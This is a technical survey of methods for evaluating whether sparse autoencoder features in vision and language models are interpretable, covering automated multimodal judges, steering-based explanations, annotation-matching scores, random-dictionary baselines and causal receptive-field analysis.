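Neurons that respond mainly to images had a mean score of 0.160, and neurons that respond mainly to text had 0.240. The difference may come from the scoring method rather than the neurons. GPT-4o predicted text activations on a scale from 0 to 10, while the image scores used segmentation masks, which can't show that a neuron is weakly active on one object and strongly active on another. Masks also work poorly for textures or moods that have no clear outline.

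Showing the image patches where a neuron was active made the explanations more precise. GPT-4o described one neuron as concerning indoor settings when given five plain photographs of rooms. When the images showed where the neuron was active, GPT-4o wrote that the neuron responds to lamps.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, also studied neurons, mostly in image encoders such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They asked GPT-5.4 directly whether each neuron was monosemantic. They gave it the 20 images that most activated the neuron, with a heatmap and an overlay for each image. GPT-5.4 had to judge whether one visual feature explained all 20, and describe that feature or say why there was none. Unlike detection or AIS, this test penalises a list of unrelated concepts.

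In larger OpenCLIP models, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of the neurons that have a close counterpart in an independently trained model to be monosemantic, and a smaller share of the neurons that don't.

The judge, GPT-5.4, was validated on a prediction task with 100 random neurons from a Base-sized OpenCLIP model, repeated five times with different neurons. After studying a neuron's top 20 images, it received ten new ones without heatmaps. Five were the next most activating images, and five were drawn at random from the bottom half of the ranking. Its accuracy was 0.792, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Precision was 0.865 and recall 0.698, so on average it found about three and a half of the five activating images per neuron and wrongly chose one of the other five for about every second neuron.

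GPT-5.4 clearly gets real information from the images and heatmaps, but the task was fairly easy because it contrasts the top of the ranking with the bottom half. People's accuracy in the forced-choice test fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme examples, and GPT-5.4's might too. The task also tests predictions, whereas the study's results depend on yes-or-no verdicts. It would be useful to know whether GPT-5.4 made its best predictions for the neurons it called monosemantic, and whether people would give the same verdicts. Dravid and colleagues did not compare the judge with human ratings.

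The verdicts depend on the number of images per neuron. Dravid and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 images, and the share of neurons judged monosemantic fell as the number rose, as expected, since two pictures nearly always have something in common. The rates began to level off at around 20 images, and the gap between the two groups of neurons stayed stable throughout. The researchers therefore treat the verdicts as evidence about relative trends. The percentage of an encoder's features judged monosemantic would mean little without the number of images used.

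The prompt tells GPT-5.4 that a neuron may be monosemantic even if the objects differ, and that the shared feature may be abstract or hard to name. This should make the judge less likely to miss textures and edges, but it also encourages it to find a shared feature in almost any set of images. A multimodal judge therefore needs the same test on random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave their annotators.

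### Explaining a feature by activating it

All these explanations start from images or passages that activate the feature, so they can describe whatever usually appears beside the feature instead of the feature itself. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) explain a feature without example images. They give a multimodal model a plain white image and add the feature's decoder direction to the activations at every position in one layer of the image encoder. Then they ask the model to describe the highlighted element and use its answer as the explanation.

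They applied this to TopK SAEs with 8,192 features, 25 of them active per patch, on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. For comparison, the same models wrote explanations from the five images that activate a feature most. A hybrid method also added the feature's direction to those five images.

Four scores measure the quality of the explanations. An overlap score compares the patches where the feature is active with the region that a segmentation model marks for the explanation. A CLIP score compares the explanation with the active parts of the images. The other two scores measure how strongly images generated from the explanation activate the feature. One of these, the AUROC, is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random ImageNet image does. The table gives the results for 1,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder. The explanations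 from top images use images with the inactive patches hidden.

| Explanation from | Overlap | AUROC | Activation by generated images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Top images | 0.206 | 0.740 | 0.365 | 0.190 |
| Top images with steering | 0.209 | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.193 |
| Steering with a random vector | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
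| Steering with permuted directions | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

Steering alone does somewhat worse than top images, and combining the two does best. The two controls show that the explanations depend on the feature's direction, not just on the prompt or on disturbing the encoder. However, some scores barely distinguish real features from random vectors. An explanation from a random vector gets a CLIP score of 0.179, only 0.007 below one from the real feature, so differences of a few thousandths between methods mean little. The AUROC separates real from random much more clearly.

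The hybrid also led in AUROC on InternVL3 and on a later layer of Gemma 3. In Gemma 3's middle layer, using heatmaps over whole images instead of hiding patches raised the top-image method's AUROC from 0.723 to 0.791 over the full set of features.

Steering is better at identifying some background features, which these averages don't show. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the overlap scores of steering and top images differed most, and found that steering often described a background where the top-image method described an animal. For one feature, the top images produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering described thin, intertwining branches with berries. In Gemma 3, the top-image method mistook a background for an animal for 125 of the 300 features when it used heatmaps, but for only 23 when inactive patches were hidden. The researchers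 chose these features because the two methods disagreed on them, so the error must be rarer in the dictionary as a whole.

Heatmaps lead to more of these errors but still get a higher AUROC, possibly because a picture generated from "bird perched on a branch" contains a branch, so it activates the branch feature even though the explanation names the wrong thing. Tests with generated images would then penalize too little the mistake that steering avoids. A stricter test would use generated images of birds without branches and branches without birds.

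Ferrando and colleagues also found steering useful for describing textures and other low-level patterns, which captions tend to omit. But the language model has to describe an unnatural input, and it can describe things that aren't there. Given the white image with no feature added, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank space, while the 27-billion version described a stylised bird in flight. This error is worrying because the method relies on the largest version, which otherwise gave the best explanations.

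Steering explanations may be too broad as well. The model is prompted to favour a general interpretation, and the language model may lose fine distinctions anyway, as LLaVA seemed to do with Pach and colleagues' golden retriever feature. Adding the feature's direction at every position also removes information about where it normally fires, so a feature for the top-left patch would be hard to recognise.

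The main limitation of steering for judging monosemanticity is that it produces only one description of each direction. If a feature fires on both koalas and hockey, the model might mention only one of them, and a reader couldn't tell from its answer that the other was missing. Top-image explanations scored better when they resembled the steering explanation for the same feature, so disagreement between the two is a useful warning that the top-image explanation may be poor. No people rated the explanations, and the evidence that steering helps comes entirely from other models' scores.

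## Whether the scores agree and whether they beat random dictionaries

Tests in recent studies cast doubt on two assumptions behind the common practice of treating a high score as evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the network itself uses. The first is that different scores measure roughly the same property. If they don't, a dictionary could look good or bad depending on the choice of score. The second is that a dictionary with nothing meaningful in it would score low.

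### How far MS and AIS agree

Chiaburu and colleagues took seven measurements of each of 27 dictionaries, one for each combination of their three SAE types, three encoders and three image collections. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of measurements. Four of the measurements were MS, AIS, density and reconstruction quality, and the other three were structural. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the average distance between a feature's direction and the nearest real patch vector. Coherence is the highest cosine similarity between any two features' directions. Connectivity is the share of feature pairs that are active together on at least one image.

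Chiaburu and colleagues counted a correlation as high if it was beyond 0.6 in either direction. Of the 21 pairs of measures, only the three pairs among density, OOD and coherence qualified. MS and AIS did not correlate highly with any other measure, and the correlation between the two is about −0.33 when calculated from the published averages. They conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that vision SAEs are interpretable.

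The three high correlations come mostly from the difference between the ReLU SAEs and the other two types. The ReLU dictionaries are the densest and have a coherence of 0.21 to 0.31, while the sparser ones range from 0.75 to 1.00. This contradicts the hope that sparse features would also have nearly orthogonal directions. But coherence is a maximum over about 75 million pairs of features, so one duplicated feature raises it to 1.

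Connectivity is 1.0000 for 23 of the 27 dictionaries, so it could hardly have correlated with anything. Such high values could easily arise by chance. A feature that is active on a random 0.8% of patches will be active somewhere in about 80% of images with 196 patches, so almost every pair of features will both be active in at least one image. Chiaburu and colleagues instead interpret the high connectivity as a sign that the features are still polysemantic.

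The disagreement between MS and AIS depends partly on this study's version of the MS formula, which rewards density. The matching pursuit SAEs, the sparsest type, always come last on MS, but they have the highest AIS in six of the nine combinations of encoder and image collection. With the weighted average, their MS could rise relative to that of the other SAEs, and the two scores might agree better.

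Combining all 27 dictionaries also hides relationships. MS and density are consistently linked, but their overall correlation is only about 0.48, which doesn't count as high. MS also varies a lot with the judging encoder and the image collection, which lowers the correlation. A low correlation in this matrix is therefore weak evidence that two measures are unrelated.

Another limitation is that 18 of the 27 dictionaries are far from sparse, so they provide little evidence about SAEs that keep a few dozen features per patch. The two averages also cover different features, since the researchers calculated AIS only for highly active ones and MS apparently for all of them. A better test would score the same features both ways within one sparse dictionary. Some disagreement would probably remain, because MS is lower for broad concepts even if they are easy to name.

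### Matching features to human annotations

If automatic scores disagree, researchers can compare the features with existing human labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs on the CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes such as bill colour, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

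They treat a feature as simply on or off for each image and compare it with each attribute. Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's active images that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute on which the feature is active. The $F_\beta$ score combines the two:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

$F_1$ weights precision and recall equally, while $F_{0.5}$ gives precision more weight. The simplest method gives each attribute the feature with the highest $F_1$. This works badly if the SAE has split the attribute across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also developed fully-binary matching pursuit (FBMP), which builds a small coalition of features for each attribute and counts it as active if any member is. FBMP picks the best-matching feature, removes the labelled images that this feature covers, and looks for the feature that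 best matches the remaining ones. It repeats this until adding another feature no longer improves the coalition's $F_1$, or until the coalition reaches a set size, usually three.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have a striped belly. Feature A is active on 40 of them and no other birds. Feature B is active on 80 of them and on 70 birds without stripes. Feature C is active on 45 striped birds that A misses and on five birds without stripes. B has the highest $F_1$, at 0.64. FBMP with $F_{0.5}$ picks A first because A has no false positives, then adds C, and together they reach an $F_1$ of 0.89.

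The MATCHScore is the average $F_1$ over all attributes. A wider dictionary has more features to choose from, so even an untrained SAE's MATCHScore rises with width. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width and call the result ΔMATCHScore.

Coalitions matched the attributes better than single features did for every type of SAE. The gain comes from how FBMP chooses the features in each coalition. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features, combining the ten features with the highest individual $F_1$ for each attribute scored 0.16 on COCO, compared with 0.40 for FBMP. All the SAEs did much worse than a classifier trained on the encoder's full vectors for each attribute, so the encoders contain information about the attributes that the features don't isolate.

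MATCHScore measures how well a dictionary covers a list of attributes, not how monosemantic its features are. With coalitions of three, at most 936 features can count towards the score on CUB and 240 on COCO. Most features in a dictionary of 4,096 therefore don't affect the score, whether they are polysemantic or represent clear concepts that nobody labelled.

The labels also introduce errors. A coalition matched to orange upperparts responded to orange birds in general. Three of them had orange underparts and were counted as mistakes, although orange is a good concept. Another coalition seemed to detect striped breasts correctly, but one of the striped birds had the wrong label.

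### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can match a label because of something that usually appears beside the labelled object. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, the best match for "sports ball" had four tennis pictures as its strongest examples, one of which showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The generator changed a bird's plumage or another aspect of its appearance, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After automatic and manual checks, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The bird pairs are not perfect. When the researchers rechecked a sample that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected about 11%.

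Their targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features respond to the change:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the added attribute's coalition switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the attribute that the edit removes, so it should be negative. If an edit replaces plain bellies with striped ones, the striped coalition might switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, while the plain coalition switches off in 45% and on in 5%. The score is then 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, because the scene edits only remove things.

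Klotz and colleagues tested four types of SAE with widths from 128 to 4,096. For CLIP on birds, ΔMATCHScore and TAPAScore changed with width in similar ways for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, whose ΔMATCHScore was highest at widths of 512 and 256 respectively. The TopK SAE's ΔMATCHScore, by contrast, rose up to a width of 2,048, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. For CLIP on scenes, ΔMATCHScore improved with width and then levelled off, while TAPAScore eventually fell for every type except Matryoshka. Matryoshka SAEs improved up to a width of 2,048 but had lower scores overall.

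The decline was weaker for DINOv2. On birds, BatchTopK stayed fairly stable, TopK and JumpReLU fell moderately, and Matryoshka did best at the largest widths. On scenes, the decline was mild. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, but their evidence against wider dictionaries comes mainly from CLIP.

The "moderate" dictionaries, with 256 or 512 features, are also narrower than the CLIP vectors they reconstruct, which have at least 768 entries. The widest dictionary has 4,096 features, compared with 49,152 in Pach and colleagues' largest. The CUB training set provides only about 6,000 whole-image vectors, and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new bird images less well as they became wider, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the decline on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving.

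Feature splitting might explain some of it. If a wide SAE has separate features for striped sparrows and striped wrens, a coalition of three features may not cover all the birds that the editor gives stripes. TAPAScore would then fall even if each feature were monosemantic. Larger coalitions would help test this.

The edits also changed the state of coalitions for attributes they were supposed to leave alone, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for a method meant to isolate one attribute. The changes don't necessarily raise TAPAScore, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

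### Dictionaries with random parts

The most direct check on a score is to apply it to a dictionary that should be meaningless. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) introduces three baselines for this, each of which keeps part of an SAE random while the rest trains normally. In the frozen decoder baseline, every feature keeps its random initial direction. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder's random weights largely determine which inputs activate each feature, and only the activation threshold and the decoder are trained.

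All the scored comparisons use text. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with an expansion factor of 32 and L0 between 80 and 320. They report in the abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random features from each SAE and then predicted which of 100 passages activated each one. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing measures how well the single most useful feature can classify texts, such as by sentiment or language. Causal editing replaces feature activations to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

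No single baseline achieved all three headline results. The table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction, where 1 is perfect.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
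| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing result comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing and interpretability results come from the soft-frozen decoder. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better than a frozen baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group "match" trained SAEs, although some of the gaps are surprisingly small.

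The interpretability test depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen baseline trains its encoder freely, so a high score for it shows that features can have interpretable activations even when their directions are nearly random, but not that random activations would look interpretable. The frozen-encoder baseline tests that, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Some of its better features seemed to have abstract meanings, so a few good examples are weak evidence about a dictionary as a whole.

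Even the soft-frozen directions aren't entirely random. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to that start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within the permitted range of any feature is practically zero. This rules out close alignment by luck, but a feature could still learn to point partly towards a concept. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. They did not report interpretability at 0.95, which would be a useful test.

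Causal editing also has a high baseline. The score averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One frozen JumpReLU dictionary on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0.000 and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. As with the forced-choice image test, where participants can answer by elimination, a score means little until someone has measured what a participant or dictionary can get without the relevant information.

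Sparse probing favors larger dictionaries, since some of 73,728 features will correlate with a topic by chance. Wider untrained SAEs likewise got higher MATCHScores on images. The scores may also be too noisy for gaps of a few hundredths to mean much. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for language-model SAEs, which includes sparse probing. He advises against using two of its metrics. He found that the others vary more between repeated evaluations of the same SAE, and distinguish less well between SAEs, than researchers had assumed.

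Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 directions active in each vector. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real features, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If real networks behave similarly, a dictionary could reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rare concepts.

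### Random dictionaries on images

For images, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. MS hardly changed between these conditions on either birds or scenes. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which is based on how well features predict labelled attributes, also hardly changed on birds, but it did change on scenes. A third measure, based on whether images keep the same neighbours after the SAE has processed them, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. MATCHScore fell clearly in both random conditions, and TAPAScore dropped almost to zero.

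The result for MS casts serious doubt on using average MS to judge a whole dictionary. It may arise partly because MS isn't corrected for a baseline, so even random activations can produce a high average on a collection of bird photographs. An untrained SAE also responds to particular directions in CLIP's space, where neighbouring images tend to be alike. But Pach and colleagues' features did score well above the baseline for unrelated ImageNet pictures. Scoring random dictionaries with the same judge and images would show how much of that lead comes from training.

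MATCHScore and TAPAScore clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, but this is an easier test than the one Korznikov and colleagues set for text. An untrained SAE is entirely random, while half of the weights in each frozen baseline can still be trained. Klotz and colleagues did not test partly frozen dictionaries, and their two measures might separate those from fully trained ones less clearly.

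Korznikov and colleagues informally compared existing SAEs on four layers of CLIP with completely random ones by looking at images from several points in each feature's activation range. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers didn't score the features, so the comparison doesn't show how a random dictionary would do on AIS or with a multimodal judge.

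### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A dictionary can also be fully trained on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with untrained ones and with versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

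One study compared SAEs trained on trained and random networks, scoring 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, where features from random networks scored lower. A high fuzzing score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

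The features themselves did differ. For each one, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and increases as the activation spreads over more. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth, so many features responded to just one or a few tokens. A random network gives the same word a similar vector each time, and an SAE can easily turn that into a feature. Such a feature may well be monosemantic, but it comes from the text instead of from anything the network learned.

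SAE researchers defended the method in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter argued that single-token features are the easiest for a language model to explain, which would account for the similar scores. Another blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to be much worse. Commenters also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. That team found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others.

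These replies convincingly explain why the scores were similar, but by their own account the scores miss something important. They also don't answer the results for frozen SAEs, which came from experiments on trained language models. Korznikov and colleagues describe those results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

The same test would be informative for vision. An untrained vision transformer's input has no repeated words, but patches of blue sky have similar pixel values, and every patch in the same position gets the same position embedding. So an SAE could plausibly find colour and position features. These might score well with a judge that is given the patches, though the position features would still score poorly on MS.

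### Whether there is one set of features to find

Even a dictionary that beats every random baseline may not contain the network's own concepts, because another SAE could break up the same activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, changing only the random starting weights. Some features had a close counterpart in the other SAE, with similar activating examples and explanations, but others had none. Smaller SAEs tended to share a larger fraction of their features. Colin and colleagues found the same instability when they retrained SAEs on vision models, and it was greater for CLIP than for DINOv2.

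Reconstruction quality doesn't show whether separately trained dictionaries are similar. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares their similarity with that of random dictionaries. When training compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random level.

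## Whether images make a feature easier or harder to judge than text

Random baselines complicate scores for both text and images, but other difficulties depend on the medium. Some researchers expect images to be easier to judge than text, though there are also good reasons to expect the opposite.

### The case for images

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* argues that images make features easier to judge because a word needs a sentence around it to have a clear meaning, whereas an image can activate a feature without further context. However, a word is comparable to an image patch, and a whole image is comparable to a passage, which also needs little extra context. Pach and colleagues could largely ignore context because most of the features they scored came from CLS tokens.

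To judge a patch feature, a viewer needs to see the image around the patch. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes a DINOv2 feature that is active on patches showing the shadows of dogs. A viewer shown only a dark square of pavement could not tell that it was a dog's shadow.

An image encoder receives only the image, so a judge who sees the whole picture sees everything that could have activated the feature. A text judge usually sees only an excerpt. Paulo and Belrose showed 32 tokens at a time, although the SAEs were trained on sequences of 2,049 tokens. If the language model processed more text than the excerpt, the reason for an activation may be in the part the judge doesn't see.

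Images may also be easier to judge because people can take in many at a glance. Each question in Pach and colleagues' user study showed 32 images, whereas 32 text passages of 32 tokens each would total roughly 770 words and take about three minutes to read. Images are therefore probably faster to judge, but a quick impression can be wrong. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which they were worst at locating.

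The last argument is that good image encoders provide a ready measure of similarity, but this advantage may have less to do with images than with features that describe the entire input. DINOv2 matched people's choices well in the user study, while the text encoder that Paulo and Belrose tried did not match human scores closely. However, the two studies measured different things, and the text encoder had only 22 million parameters. It also had a harder task, because it compared whole passages to judge features that are active on particular tokens, while DINOv2 compared whole pictures to judge features of whole pictures. DINOv2 would have similar trouble with a patch feature for polka dots.

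### Which attribute the feature responds to

A photograph shows an object, its texture and colours, a background and a layout. If the pictures that activate a feature share several of these, any of them could be the reason it activates. A judge can easily pick the wrong one, as when some explanations in Ferrando and colleagues' study named a bird instead of the branches around it.

Suppose five attributes appear in every one of a feature's top pictures. The feature might require any one of them or any combination, which makes $2^5 - 1 = 31$ possibilities. Another activating picture that lacks one of the five rules out the 16 possibilities that include that attribute and leaves 15. A picture that lacks two of them leaves seven. Varied examples are therefore much more informative than similar ones, but MS gives a high score to a feature with near-identical pictures, which leave the most explanations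 open.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses varied examples for this or a similar reason. For each of the 100 features with the highest monosemanticity scores, the researchers took the 20 scans that activated it most and picked five that were as dissimilar as possible. MedGemma 27B, a multimodal medical model, then described the feature from those five scans and their metadata. The researchers checked the descriptions with a matching task that used descriptions of four randomly chosen other features as distractors. Random distractors will usually differ from the right answer in several ways, so a model could succeed without knowing which attribute matters. Distractors with the same anatomy but a different type of scan would be a stricter test.

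*AnyBottle* (2026) gives a model that labels visual features a checklist for telling attributes apart. If its first guess is an object, the model checks whether the feature responds to the object's texture or material instead, whether it still fires when the colour changes, and whether it fires on the object without the surrounding scene. For example, top images that show the same fur on dogs of many breeds and in many poses suggest that the feature responds to texture rather than shape. The model can also run new images through the network, and it must report whether experiments confirmed the label or the label is based only on the top examples.

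Text has the same problem in principle, since a passage combines a topic, a tone, a grammatical structure and particular words. But text SAEs usually work on tokens, so a judge can see which words the feature is active on. In images, a feature on CLIP's CLS token has no corresponding patch to highlight, and a patch feature may be active on a patch that doesn't contain what activated it.

### Features without names and patches without borders

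Some visual features are consistent but have no everyday name. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DINOv2 with 32,000 features, eight of them active per token. Among the features most useful for classifying images, they found "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere except on a particular object. These features stop firing when the object is removed from the picture, so they are not simply background detectors. An accurate label for one would be "everything except the rabbit, in images that contain a rabbit", but a rater who looks at the active patches will see grass and sky. Fel and colleagues also found families of features for object borders and depth cues.

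These features are harder to describe than features for dogs or polka dots, so they will tend to do badly on any score that depends on a short explanation. A low score doesn't mean they are polysemantic. An intruder test with images would be a fairer measure of an "Elsewhere" feature than AIS because it needs no explanation, though the judge would need to see the whole picture with the active patches marked.

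Some text features are also hard to name. Paulo and colleagues, for example, could describe one only by its effect on the model's output. Such features may well be more common in vision, since images aren't made to be put into words, but researchers don't seem to have counted them in both images and text.

Patches are also hard to describe. A judge can usually read a highlighted token, but a patch may contain half an ear and some grass. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that their captioning grid is fixed regardless of what is in the scene, and suggest dividing images into irregular regions instead. This would produce better captions, but the feature would still have one activation per square.

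### Whether a feature fires where its cause is

A heatmap shows where a feature is active, but not necessarily which parts of the image activated it, because self-attention lets a patch's vector reflect things in other patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) tested whether the patches on which a feature fires are the ones that made it fire.

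They trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer of a CLIP model, ViT-L/14, using 500 million image patches from ImageNet. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), starts from one activation $z_k$ of feature $k$ in image $I$ and gives every input patch $p$ a score for its contribution:

$$\text{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\, A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

The resulting map is the feature's effective receptive field (ERF). $A$ is an attribution method, which divides credit for an output among the inputs. The preferred method, AttnLRP, passes credit from the activation back through the SAE's encoder and the layers of CLIP to the image. At each attention step, it divides the credit among the tokens that supplied information.

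A feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" is most active on a patch of background floor in one picture, but its ERF highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Another feature looks like a detector for open mouths, but its ERF also includes the eyes and nose, so Han and colleagues interpret it as a roaring face.

They tested the maps by starting with a blank image, adding patches from the original in order of importance, and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. They summarised the result of this insertion test as the area under the curve (AUC). Suppose that adding a quarter, half and three quarters of the patches in ERF order restores 70%, 90% and 100% of the original activation. The AUC is then about 0.78. If adding the same fractions in order of activation restores 10%, 30% and 70%, the AUC is 0.40, so the ERF is better at finding the patches that matter.

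Han and colleagues report that ERF order clearly beat activation order across the layers. AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods they compared, ahead of KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients. The ERF gave a modest improvement even for features that fire in the right place. The paper plots the AUCs but doesn't give the values in the text.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the ERF. These "non-local" features were rare before layer 9, and the few that appeared there were all CLS-token features. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 22%. The sample also isn't random. A Matryoshka SAE pushes general concepts into its first features, so the share in the rest of the dictionary could be quite different.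 They also acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

The word "causal" is a little strong for this evidence. AttnLRP estimates contributions from a single pass through the network and doesn't change the image. The insertion test does change the image, but a few patches on a blank canvas are unlike CLIP's normal inputs. It also measures only whether the chosen patches are sufficient to activate the feature, not whether they are necessary. Han and colleagues state that "Despair" fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Establishing that would require images of pills without the face and of the face without pills, and they don't describe such a test.

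The same researchers, Kim, Han and Kwak, are more cautious in a later paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026). They keep the acronym, now written CAFE, but change "Causal" to "Concept-Anchored". They call the insertion test a proxy and report that ERF order "generally" does better. In one added example, a layer-22 feature fires at seemingly arbitrary places, but its ERFs pick out three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The feature seems to stand for "three". In another example, a CLS-token feature draws on green areas across the whole scene, which no single patch could have shown.

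The "three" feature may be entirely monosemantic, yet it would fail a test of location. AIS would pair its activations with captions of whatever is in the active cells, so the feature would almost certainly score low. Activation heatmaps would mislead people and multimodal judges in the same way. Colin and colleagues' clicking task is less exposed to this problem because its RISE heatmaps show which parts of the image affect the activation.

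Context can also mislead judges of text features, and Han and colleagues suggest extending their method to language models. Text is easier to judge in one respect, because a token in most language models receives information only from the tokens before it, so the judge has to search in only one direction. In a vision transformer, any patch can influence any other, and ViT-L/14 has 256 patches at 224 × 224 pixels.

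### A hockey feature and a statistics feature

A judge has to rule out other explanations that could fit a feature's top examples, as two features about sport illustrate. Pach and colleagues show a feature with an MS of 0.9 whose top pictures are all of hockey. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows one that is active on tokens relating to sports statistics, in a language model that sorts news articles by topic. The table lists other possible explanations for each feature, with an input that would test each one. These are hypotheses based on the papers' descriptions, and neither paper tests them.

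| Hockey feature: it may respond to | Test picture | Statistics feature: it may respond to | Test passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey sticks | Sticks on a shop wall | Any number | Share prices |
| Ice | Figure skaters | Sports words, with or without numbers | A story about a coach's resignation |
| Large white areas | The same match with the ice tinted green | The format of a score, such as 3–1 | A court ruling by 3–1 |
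| Helmets and padding | American football | Names of teams and players | A squad list |
| A crowd behind a barrier | A concert | Any word in a match report | A match report's description of the weather |
| Small figures on a wide, plain floor | Dancers on a stage | One sport only | Statistics from other sports |

The lists are equally long, so ambiguity between attributes is not unique to images. But the highlighted tokens are evidence against some of the text hypotheses. If only the numbers in a match report are highlighted, the feature probably doesn't respond to every word in the report. The hockey feature comes from an SAE on CLS tokens, so the judge has only the pictures, with no highlighting.

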